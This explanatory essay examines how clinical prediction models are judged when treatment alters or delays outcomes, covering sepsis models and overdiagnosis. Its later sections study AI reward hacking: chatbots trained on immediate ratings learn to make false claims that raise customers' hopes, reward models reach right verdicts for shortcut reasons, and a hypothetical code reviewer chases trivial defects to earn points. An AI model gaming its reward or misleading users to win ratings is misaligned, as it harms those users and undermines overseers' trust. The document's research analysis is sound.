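The asthma rule never guided treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyses what can happen when doctors do act on a prediction, using a deliberately simple case. Each patient has one feature X with two possible values, such as a slow-growing or fast-growing tumour. Doctors give or withhold a treatment T, and the outcome Y either happens or does not. Before they have the model, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome exceeds a threshold.

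The paper defines two properties of a model used in this way:

- It is self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before.
- It is harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than before.

The main theorem is that a model can be both self-fulfilling and harmful, even if the mix of patients stays the same. Suppose the outcome is survival, and doctors used to treat everyone but now use the model to withhold treatment from one group. If the treatment never lowers a patient's chance of survival, the model is always self-fulfilling, regardless of its original AUC. It is also harmful if the treatment had been helping that group.

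In the paper's example, a hospital wants to reduce overtreatment with radiotherapy among people with end-stage cancer. It decides to treat only the patients a model predicts will live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better against fast-growing tumours. In an illustration with invented numbers, there are 1,000 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy doubles six-month survival for those with fast-growing tumours but does nothing for those with slow-growing ones.

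| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 400 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Survivors whom the model rated higher | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 800 (75%) |
| Deaths among those it rated lower, as a share of all deaths | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 800 of 1,200 (67%) |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

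Van Amsterdam and colleagues show in an earlier version of the paper that when there are only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of the two percentages above it. Under the new policy, 200 more patients die within six months. The AUC still rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because only the patients with the worse outlook lose their treatment, which widens the gap between the two groups.

The paper's simulations produced AUC increases of more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The policy is also plausible. Doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, because they expect the treatment to be futile.

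However, the definition of harm counts only the predicted outcome. Radiotherapy has side effects, and some patients might reasonably decline it even if it improved their chance of living six months. In a shortage, withholding treatment from one patient may also save another. The theorem shows that a loss of life cannot be detected from the AUC, but it does not address whether avoiding side effects or saving other patients could justify that loss.

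### What calibration can reveal

A hospital could also check whether the model is calibrated, meaning that about 40% of patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example, the model would fail this check, because it predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them now survive.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if, for every group of patients, either the treatment decision has not changed or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. They conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions, which goes too far in cases of overdiagnosis. If a model predicting cancer deaths led surgeons to stop operating on harmless tumours, the number of deaths would not change and the model would stay calibrated, but patients would avoid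 needless operations.

When a model loses calibration, developers often retrain it on recent data, which can entrench the error. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps decide who gets a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. Doctors offer it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so doctors withhold the machine and the patient dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0%. The machines may have improved in the meantime, but no similar patient gets one, so the data contain no evidence of it.

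Just as a treated patient's survival does not show whether they were cured or never in danger, a patient's death after doctors withhold treatment does not show whether treatment would have saved them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. A prediction of death is of the second kind if the patient would have died even with treatment, but it looks equally correct in either case. According to the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), researchers have observed self-fulfilling predictions in decisions about resuscitation.

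Training a model to anticipate the effect of its own prediction may not solve the problem. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a rule of this kind, which chooses the prediction most likely to come true once made, and warns that good results with this method can be misleading. Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of surviving if the model predicts survival and doctors treat, and a 90% chance of dying if it predicts death and they do not. The rule predicts death, because that prediction is more likely to be correct.

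### When a useful model appears to fail

The opposite mistake is to abandon a useful model because successful treatment has lowered its measured accuracy. Suppose a model rates 1,000 patients as high-risk and another 1,000 as low-risk. Without treatment, 400 of the high-risk patients and 100 of the low-risk patients have a heart attack, so the AUC is 0.70. Doctors then treat the high-risk group with a drug that cuts its heart attacks to 100. The two groups now have the same rate, and the AUC falls to 0.50, no better than chance, even though treating the patients the model flagged prevented 300 heart attacks.

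Whether a change in AUC is good news therefore depends on whom doctors treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possibilities in their simple setting:

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
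| Patients likely to do badly | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to do badly | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The paper recommends the table only for judging models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper trial. Before deploying a model, hospitals rarely treated everyone or no one, and the paper does not extend the result to policies of treating only some patients.

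*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this apparent failure with a published model based on hospital records. The simulation kept the model's predictions the same but changed the data as if doctors had treated more of the patients it flagged and prevented some of the bad outcomes. The model's AUC fell further when doctors intervened more often and when the treatment worked better.

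Judging the model only on untreated patients does not solve the problem. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, point out that these are disproportionately patients with low predicted risk. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate what would have happened without the model. If it affects care only through its alerts, then

corrected predictive value = observed predictive value − (change in the overall rate of bad outcomes due to the model) / (share of patients flagged).

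In the heart attack example, the observed predictive value is 10%. The model reduced the overall rate by 15 percentage points, from 25% to 10%, and flagged half the patients. The corrected value is therefore 10% + 15%/0.5 = 40%, which is the flagged patients' true risk without treatment. The 15-point reduction is hard to measure in practice. A hospital could compare the rates before and after it installed the model, but other aspects of care may have changed too. Ansari and colleagues derive the reduction from an estimate of how well the treatment works, so any error in that estimate carries over to the corrected value.

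### Overdiagnosis of sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. Patients recover or die within weeks, so researchers do not have to wait decades for outcomes as they do in cancer screening. *Quantifying machine learning-induced overdiagnosis in sepsis* used these faster outcomes to look for overdiagnosis while a model was still in development.

The researchers trained a model on the first 24 hours of data from 39,216 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, and it reached an AUC of 0.86. They kept the correctly classified patients who had at least three relevant tests or treatments on record, leaving 680 with sepsis and 741 without. They grouped these patients into 24 clusters by the order in which doctors had tested and treated them. Then they looked for clusters in which most patients did not have sepsis and those who did fared no worse than the rest. Two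 clusters met both criteria, and the 29 sepsis patients in them (4.3% of the 680) were the potential cases of overdiagnosis.

The method is quick, but it can't rule out that the 29 patients did well because antibiotics worked. With so few patients, it could also miss a real difference in death rates. Since the researchers kept only cases where the model agreed with the label, any overdiagnosis they found came from the definition of sepsis, which the model had learned to reproduce.

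### Models that relearn the definition

Most sepsis models use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected or confirmed infection plus a score of at least 2 on SOFA, a scale of organ failure. In hospital records, researchers usually infer a suspected infection from orders for antibiotics and blood cultures, so the label partly records what a doctor decided to do.

*Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) shows that a model given the measurements that define its label can learn just that definition. The study used data from 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim, Germany. The liver part of the SOFA score depends entirely on bilirubin, a substance in the blood. A model using four other measurements explained 26% of the variation in liver scores. When bilirubin was added, the model explained 100%, reproduced the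 cut-offs in the definition and ignored the other measurements.

The same thing happened with sepsis, where adding "suspected infection" to the inputs raised the figure from 6% to 98%. Nearly every patient in the data with an infection also had a SOFA score of at least 2, so a doctor's suspicion of infection was enough for the model to identify sepsis.

Such a model fails when the measurement that defines the score is missing. A neural network trained on 43 measurements predicted liver scores with 97% accuracy. When Hagmann and colleagues withheld bilirubin during testing, the network predicted a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases and its accuracy dropped to 76.3%, about the same as always predicting 0.

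The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial warning system, appears to have had a related weakness. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on patients at a Michigan hospital. Its AUC was 0.62 when they counted predictions up to the time a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they excluded predictions made after doctors had recognised the condition. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that doctors' suspicions can influence the model's predictions through the tests and treatments they order.

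The updated version does much better, so the old model's weakness is avoidable. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four American hospital systems, and only slightly lower ones, 0.80 to 0.90, when measured against the time doctors recognised sepsis. When the model correctly predicted sepsis, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors recognised it, depending on the site.

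The figures still depend on whether researchers evaluate the model by patient or by prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the updated model had an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. A doctor sees the predictions one at a time and does not know which will be the highest.

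The label may also come too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicted the label four hours ahead would raise the alarm three hours after these clinicians would have started antibiotics. If early antibiotics prevent organ failure, the patient may never meet the definition, so a correct and useful alarm counts as a false positive.

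### Trials that count deaths

Hospitals can avoid some of these problems by testing whether patients do better when doctors have the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign whole groups of caregivers to work with or without the model. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) describes such a trial of CONCERN, an early warning system based on nurses' records. The system reduced deaths by 35.6%. Harmless cases cannot inflate this result if the investigators count deaths among all patients, including those the system did not flag.

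Studies without randomisation are harder to interpret. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) describes a study of another sepsis alert, TREWS, in 6,877 patients at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But clinicians may have responded faster to patients with clearer symptoms or on better-staffed wards, and either difference could have affected survival.

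*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for another randomised trial in several hospitals that will introduce an AI system in stages. Trials like these can show whether a model saves lives overall, but not which of the treated patients would have recovered anyway.

### What it takes to predict the untreated outcome

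To identify overdiagnosed patients, a model would have to predict Y₀, the outcome without treatment. The obvious approach is to learn from people whom doctors did not treat:

P(Y₀ = 1|x) = P(Y = 1|x, untreated).

This equation holds if, among patients with the same recorded information x, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would fare without treatment. Randomisation ensures this. With ordinary records, x has to include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, an assumption known as no unmeasured confounding. If a surgeon operates on the tumours that feel hard but does not record how they feel, the untreated tumours will be the softer ones. If softer tumours are less dangerous, the model will underestimate the danger of tumours in general. Ansari and colleagues note that the assumption cannot be tested, because the test would need the information that was not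 recorded.

Adding treatment as an input to the model does not remove the need for this assumption. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so treatment often appears to increase risk. The model may then predict a worse outcome for a patient because doctors have started treating them.

The data must also contain enough untreated patients of every relevant kind. One common method gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. If doctors leave one in five patients of some kind untreated, each untreated patient counts as five. If they leave one in a hundred untreated, each counts as a hundred, and a single death can change the estimate drastically. If they treat everyone of that kind, there are no untreated patients from which to estimate the risk without treatment.

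Suppose doctors treat 95 of every 100 patients with a certain tumour, and one of the five untreated patients dies of it. Four of the treated patients also die of it, and we can assume they would have died without treatment too. The other 91 treated patients survive, and each was either cured or never in danger, so the number who would have died without treatment could be anywhere from 5 to 96 in 100. Records from a million such patients would give the same range, because it comes from the share of patients doctors treat, not the size of the sample.

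Randomised trials can help show how patients would fare, but only under the policies they compare. ProtecT can show how men fare under monitoring with the option of later treatment, but not how they would fare with no treatment at all. Balcarcel and colleagues add that models of this kind need detailed data on many patients, which few trials collect. For decisions about withdrawing life support, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving more weight to patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis, and less to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That would weaken the feedback loop but leave fewer cases to learn from, and doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for continuing to treat those patients.

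## Language models trained on approval now or on results later

Hospital models learn from what happened to patients, even if treatment has altered it. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, often train them on ratings that people give before anything has happened. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People, or another language model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
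2. Developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, to predict these choices. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time.
3. Developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

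Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot which television to buy. The value of the advice depends on the television the customer takes home, but the customer usually rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation. The rating then reflects how the customer expects the purchase to turn out, which depends largely on what the chatbot said. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes. These ratings are worse labels than biopsy results in one respect, because a chatbot can turn a bad rating into a good one by making a false claim, while a mammography program can't turn healthy tissue into cancer by giving it a high score.

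### Ratings after a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues propose that raters should judge after seeing the consequences. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical, so their method simulates them:

1. A language model playing the customer talks to the chatbot and then buys one of three products or nothing.
2. A world model, meaning a model that predicts the consequences of actions, supplies the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed.
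3. The simulated customer compares two shopping trips, knowing how each turned out.
4. The researchers train the chatbot on these comparisons with the same algorithms as in RLHF.

The outcome must not depend on what the chatbot claimed. One way to ensure this is to leave the conversation out of the world model's instructions, so that the chatbot cannot improve the result the rater sees by exaggerating.

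Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on what raters lose by seeing only the first N steps of the future. Suppose rewards at each step lie between r_min and r_max, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The estimated difference in value between two chatbots is then wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the total discounted future reward is at most 10, and 50 steps of hindsight leave an error of at most 0.05. The bound shrinks this fast only because distant events count for so little. With γ = 0.99, the same 50 steps could miss 60% of the total. If a death in 20 years matters almost as much as one today, raters need to follow outcomes for a very long time, as was also necessary in the prostate trials.

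The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The chatbot could see eight features of each option, while the customer had to ask about them. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, a small language model.

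| How the researchers trained the chatbot | Satisfaction rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| On immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| On hindsight, with a large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| On hindsight, with the small chatbot model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings led to almost perfect satisfaction but bad purchases. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B.

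| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants could not tell the two chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. The purchases were imaginary and the chatbots' replies were scripted, so the study tests the idea cleanly but provides limited evidence about real conversations.

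### When the simulation is wrong or shows too little

The weaker world model kept most of the benefit, which is encouraging. But a fixed list of features determined the outcome of each purchase, making that outcome far easier to predict than the course of a tumour.

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model do little damage because those errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. This removes the reward for distorting answers to persuade the customer, but training will still favour any advice whose consequences the world model overrates. For example, a world model might learn from hospital records that patients with screen-detected cancers do well after surgery. It would then predict a good result whether or not the tumour was dangerous, and a medical chatbot trained on its predictions would learn to recommend surgery.

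Even a correct simulation can leave out information needed to judge a recommendation. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on hindsight recommended one for $950 and said it was the only suitable option, although another suitable one cost $770. The dishwasher the customer bought had the racks, so the outcome looked fine. The true utility was only 0.81 by the researchers' formula, but a customer who never hears about the cheaper dishwasher has no reason to complain.

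An overdiagnosed patient is in a similar position. Ten years after a needless operation, the patient is alive and, as Welch and Black observed, likely to believe that screening saved them. They would probably give a higher rating then than on the day of the diagnosis. Liang and colleagues also tested an "oracle" version of their method that gives the rater all the hindsight information. This is possible in a simulated shop but not for a treated patient, because nobody knows what would have happened without treatment.

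### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Since outcomes are slow and simulations are fallible, developers might instead check how a reward model reaches its verdicts. Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how well such reasons match those of human experts, which they call rationale consistency:

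1. A language model splits each expert's written explanation into separate points based on evidence.
2. The model under test lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, and gives its verdict.
3. Another language model pairs these reasons with the expert's points and scores each pair from 0 to 1. It can use each reason only once, so a single vague reason cannot match several points.
4. The total is divided by the number of expert points and averaged over all cases.

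In one case, the request was for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The experts preferred the second of two answers, partly because the first exceeded the limit and never named the game. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second answer. o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini gave none and instead praised the answer's emojis and its label "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length.

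Across the whole test, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a reward for matching the experts' reasons, so a correct verdict with poorly matching reasons received little reward. This raised consistency to 0.37. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, was 82.0%, compared with 75.7% for the version trained on verdicts alone. Rewarding only the reasons did not work, because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted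 them.

Wang and colleagues call the original problem "deceptive alignment", a term that AI safety researchers usually reserve for a system that behaves well in training in order to pursue other aims later. Their results are evidence of shortcuts but not of such a plan.

Checking a program's reasons would help if it recognised cancer from the make of the scanner, but would help less with overdiagnosis. A pathologist who calls a harmless tumour cancer has good reasons, and a program could reproduce them all. Experts cannot read the signal in a test like Galleri, so they have no reasons of their own to compare with the program's. A model's written reasons may also be justifications added afterwards that have little to do with how it reached its verdict.

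### When harder optimization separates a proxy from its goal

In the shopping experiment, satisfaction rose while utility fell. Proxy optimization does not always end this way, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows how the result depends on the errors in the proxy. It covers only the regressional kind of Goodhart's law. Let V be the true value of an answer and X the rater's error, so that the score is U = V + X. Suppose someone generates a vast number of answers and keeps only those that score above a threshold t. The paper analyzes how the average V of the kept answers changes as t rises.

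A high score requires a high V, a high X or some of each, and most high scores will come from the most likely combination. In a normal distribution, extreme values become rare so quickly that fewer than 1% of the values more than four standard deviations above the mean are also more than five above it. If V and X are both normal, a very high score most likely comes from fairly high values of both, so V keeps rising with t.

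In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much less rare. If the chance that an error exceeds x falls in proportion to 1/x², then 64% of the errors above 4 also exceed 5. With errors like these and a normal V, nearly all the highest scores come from enormous errors. The average V rises at first and then falls back:

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

The answers that pass the strictest selection are no better on average than answers picked at random. The proof requires V and X to be independent and X to have a sufficiently heavier tail than V. If the tail of X is lighter than exponential, as in a normal distribution, V instead rises as far as it can.

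RLHF penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour, usually with a penalty based on a measure called KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that this penalty can fail to prevent the catastrophe when errors are heavy-tailed. For example, suppose one answer in 100 million originally has an error above 10,000 points, and the model learns to produce such answers once in every thousand. Its average score rises by at least 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01, because 999 answers in a thousand are unchanged.

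*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that its assumptions often fail. Training a model differs from picking the best of many random answers, and V and X are unlikely to be independent, since ambitious plans have larger effects and are harder to evaluate. If V and X are independent, selecting on the score can never make the average V worse than choosing at random would, but if they are not, it can do so even when raters are right on average at every level of true value.

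Independence fails in screening because of length bias. Counting one harmless tumour as a success is an error of limited size, so heavy tails are not the problem there.

### Must maximizing a proxy eventually do harm?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make a more general claim. They describe the world as a list of features, such as happiness and beauty, and the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature uses more of them. They prove that a process that fully maximizes the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were any higher, the process could raise the proxy by moving resources from that feature to one the proxy includes. They conclude that, under a further mathematical condition, pursuing the proxy will eventually reduce true utility.

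In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the theorem about omitted features but not the condition. In his example, true utility is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy is happiness alone. Limited resources allow about 4.25 units of happiness if beauty falls to zero. Maximizing happiness therefore lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25 when starting from 3 units of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 when starting from 2 units of each. The condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't guarantee harm unless omitted features can fall far enough. The condition also excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can clearly fail for those functions too.

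Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today and every attainable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy must eventually leave us worse off than when we started.

Thyroid screening probably meets this condition at the extreme. Small cancers were so common in the Finnish autopsies that a health service that maximized diagnoses could end up operating on nearly everyone. But real programmes stop far short of the maximum, and the theorem doesn't show when the harm begins. We therefore can't use it to tell whether the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women in MASAI were worth finding.

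Neth's most practical suggestion is to pursue a proxy only until true utility starts to fall. He concedes that this is hard when effects are delayed or have other causes, which is the situation in cancer screening.

### A code reviewer rewarded for each confirmed defect

In a hypothetical example, a company trains an AI code reviewer by giving it one point for every defect that an engineer confirms. The reviewer has 100 hours of computing time. In code that customers use every day, which engineers have already checked many times, it finds one real defect every five hours, and half of these would cause trouble. In old code for rarely used options, it finds two real defects an hour, but only one in fifty would ever cause trouble.

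| | Heavily used code only | Half the time on each | Rarely used code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real defects (points earned) | 20 | 110 | 200 |
| Share of reports that are real | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Defects that would have mattered | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Engineers' time at two hours per defect | 40 hours | 220 hours | 400 hours |

Training pushes the reviewer towards the last column, where it earns ten times as many points but finds fewer than half as many defects that matter. An engineer who checks whether each report is real won't notice the problem, because the share of real reports is the same in every column. The extra points all come from real defects, just as overdiagnosed cancers are real cancers.

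In software security, too, a reported problem can be real without being consequential. In November 2026, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent 45 suspected vulnerabilities to the developers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, reports that the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 (80%) to be "just bugs". Three were not bugs at all, and one report had the problem backwards. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Among ordinary vulnerability reports earlier in the year, about 43% were just bugs. Stenberg adds that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into.

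The comparison is not quite fair to the scanner, which had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. Curl had also recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. The 36 bugs are false positives if the label is "vulnerability", but if the label is "defect" they are correct detections and something like overdiagnosis.

Anthropic's public dashboard uses a label closer to "defect". By November it listed 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, and outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they reviewed. Anthropic calls this 94.2% the true positive rate, though in the terms used here it is a predictive value. According to *About this dashboard*, the figure includes duplicates and flaws that developers decided not to fix. An earlier update from Anthropic did check severity. Of 1,752 findings that its model had rated high or critical, 90.6% were real, but reviewers agreed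 with the rating for only 62.4%. More than a quarter were therefore real but less serious than rated.

Confirming findings also takes scarce expertise. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human validation as the bottleneck. These figures don't show how Anthropic trained its models, so they are not evidence that a reward per defect caused the pattern.

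*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, counted 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers were known to have exploited only two. The other 440 are not necessarily harmless. Attackers may not have got to them yet, and where developers fixed a flaw in time, nobody can observe whether it would have been exploited, just as nobody can observe whether a tumour would have caused harm once a surgeon has removed it.

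AI reviewers have also been useful to curl. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) credits earlier AI tools with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes in under a year and finding probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg argues that developers cannot ignore AI-assisted reports, because the reports are typically accurate and some of the flaws they describe are dangerous.

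### How code review differs from screening

A mammography program scores the images that a clinic gives it, but a code reviewer can choose where to look. It can search whichever part of the code earns the most reward, so its mix of harmless and consequential findings depends on the reward as well as on what flaws exist. The scan of curl by Anthropic's Mythos model shows why a reviewer might have good reason to look outside the most heavily used code. The scan's report described new flaws in the heavily used code as unlikely because others had tested it so thoroughly, and the scan found none there. A reviewer that looks where defects remain will therefore often search code where few people would notice them.

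A tumour that has caused no symptoms for 30 years is probably harmless, but attackers may seek out a software flaw that no user has triggered in that time. Stenberg's observation that users never encounter these bugs is therefore better evidence about the risk of accidents than about the risk of attacks.

In other ways, code is easier to judge. Engineers can run a program with and without the defect and try to break both versions, whereas doctors cannot observe the same patient with and without surgery. A needless repair also does less harm than a needless operation, although it takes time and can introduce new defects.

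The company could base the reviewer's reward on the severity of the defects it finds instead of their number. That would remove most of the incentive to collect trivial findings, if engineers can judge severity. But if they rate severity from the reviewer's own report, the reviewer can get a higher reward by making a defect sound dangerous, just as the shop's chatbot did by making a television sound suitable.

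## Ways to check a classifier when the outcome is late or altered

Doctors cannot observe the same patient both with and without treatment. To learn whether a classifier's verdicts are worth acting on, researchers therefore have to compare groups of people, go back to old records, or use checks that need no outcome. None of these approaches overcomes all three problems of a wrong target, a long delay and confounding by intervention.

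### Randomized screening, followed to death

Investigators can randomly assign people to screening or no screening and count deaths from the disease in both groups, as they did in the prostate cancer trial ERSPC. Finding harmless disease cannot improve the result, because nobody would have died of it. Treatment does not bias the comparison either, because the trial measures the combined effect of screening and the treatment that follows.

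Such trials have to be very large. Suppose investigators want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The number of people they need in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. After 23 years of ERSPC, 1.6% of the control group and 1.4% of the screening group had died of prostate cancer. Detecting that difference takes about 58,000 people per group.

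A trial would usually compare a new classifier with existing screening, so the difference in death rates is likely to be smaller. If the classifier lowered the death rate from 1.4% to 1.3%, the trial would need about 209,000 people per group. Developers would probably replace the classifier several times before such a trial ended.

A count of deaths also leaves out the harm to people who were overdiagnosed. Investigators have to use excess incidence to estimate that harm separately, which takes many more years of follow-up after the last screen. They can avoid waiting for deaths by counting late-stage cancers instead, but only if that surrogate meets something close to the Prentice condition.

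### Acting on only some of the alarms

Most people in a screening trial test negative, which changes little for them. Investigators could therefore test everyone and randomize only those who test positive, so that doctors act on half of the positive results.

In an invented example, a classifier flags a tenth of the people tested, and half of all deaths from the disease would occur in that tenth. Of the flagged people, 8% die if doctors don't act and 6% die if they do. Acting therefore averts two deaths per 1,000 people tested, the same benefit as in ERSPC. But the trial needs about 2,550 flagged people per group, which means testing 51,000 people instead of enrolling 116,000.

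However, the investigators would have to hide a possible cancer from half of the people flagged. This is defensible only if participants have agreed to it and nobody yet knows whether acting on the alarm helps. Both conditions may hold for a lesion that doctors already suspect is harmless, but an ethics committee would be right to refuse to let investigators hide a probable invasive cancer.

The blood test trial NHS-Galleri avoided the problem because the laboratory stored the control group's blood untested, so it had no results to withhold. Researchers could do the same with mammograms by running an AI on the control group's images only after follow-up has ended.

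### Silent running

A hospital can also use silent running, in which it records a classifier's verdicts for every patient without showing them to anyone who could act on them. The verdicts cannot change treatment, so they cannot become self-fulfilling predictions, which can make a harmful model look accurate.

Silent running is most informative about patients whom the classifier flags and doctors do not. Suppose a program silently flags 1,000 women whose mammograms radiologists have cleared. Over the next six years, 80 of them develop symptoms of breast cancer and ordinary screening finds cancer in another 120. The 80 were probably in danger, while the 120 have a mixture of dangerous and harmless cancers. The other 800 had either no cancer or one that caused no symptoms. The hospital can't tell which of the 800 were false positives and which had harmless cancers, but it knows that acting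 on every alarm would have meant investigating 800 women who had no diagnosis within six years.

Silent running does not shorten the wait for outcomes. Doctors also continue ordinary care, so if they notice the same tumour and remove it, the record still doesn't show whether it was dangerous. The method therefore suits sepsis, where outcomes arrive within weeks, better than slow cancers.

Whether investigators can ethically hide a program's scores from doctors depends on what they know about the program. An untested program's scores may mean very little, but if the first results show that nine in ten of its highest scores precede a serious cancer, the investigators can't keep hiding those scores. They could agree in advance to tell a doctor about any score above a certain level. They would then stop learning what happens to untreated people with the highest scores, who may be the patients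 for whom this matters most.

### Old inputs with known outcomes

Researchers can test a new model without waiting by running it on archived inputs whose outcomes are already known. Ji and colleagues did this when they compared a program's grades of old prostate biopsies with later deaths. Nobody has to hide the model's output, and researchers can test many models on the same archive.

But the archive reflects the decisions of the doctors who created it. Suppose a set of old mammograms contains 60 harmless tumours, and radiologists found 30 of them at the time. Scored against the archive, a new program that finds the same 30 gets 30 true positives, while one that finds the other 30 gets 30 false positives, because those women have no diagnosis on record. Both programs would overdiagnose 30 women, but the one that agrees with the old radiologists scores better.

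Archives also leave out people who never came for a test, and they contain images from scanners that hospitals no longer use. Treatment may have changed too, so a type of tumour that killed patients in 2000 may be curable today. If surgeons removed a tumour, the archive cannot show how it would have developed without treatment.

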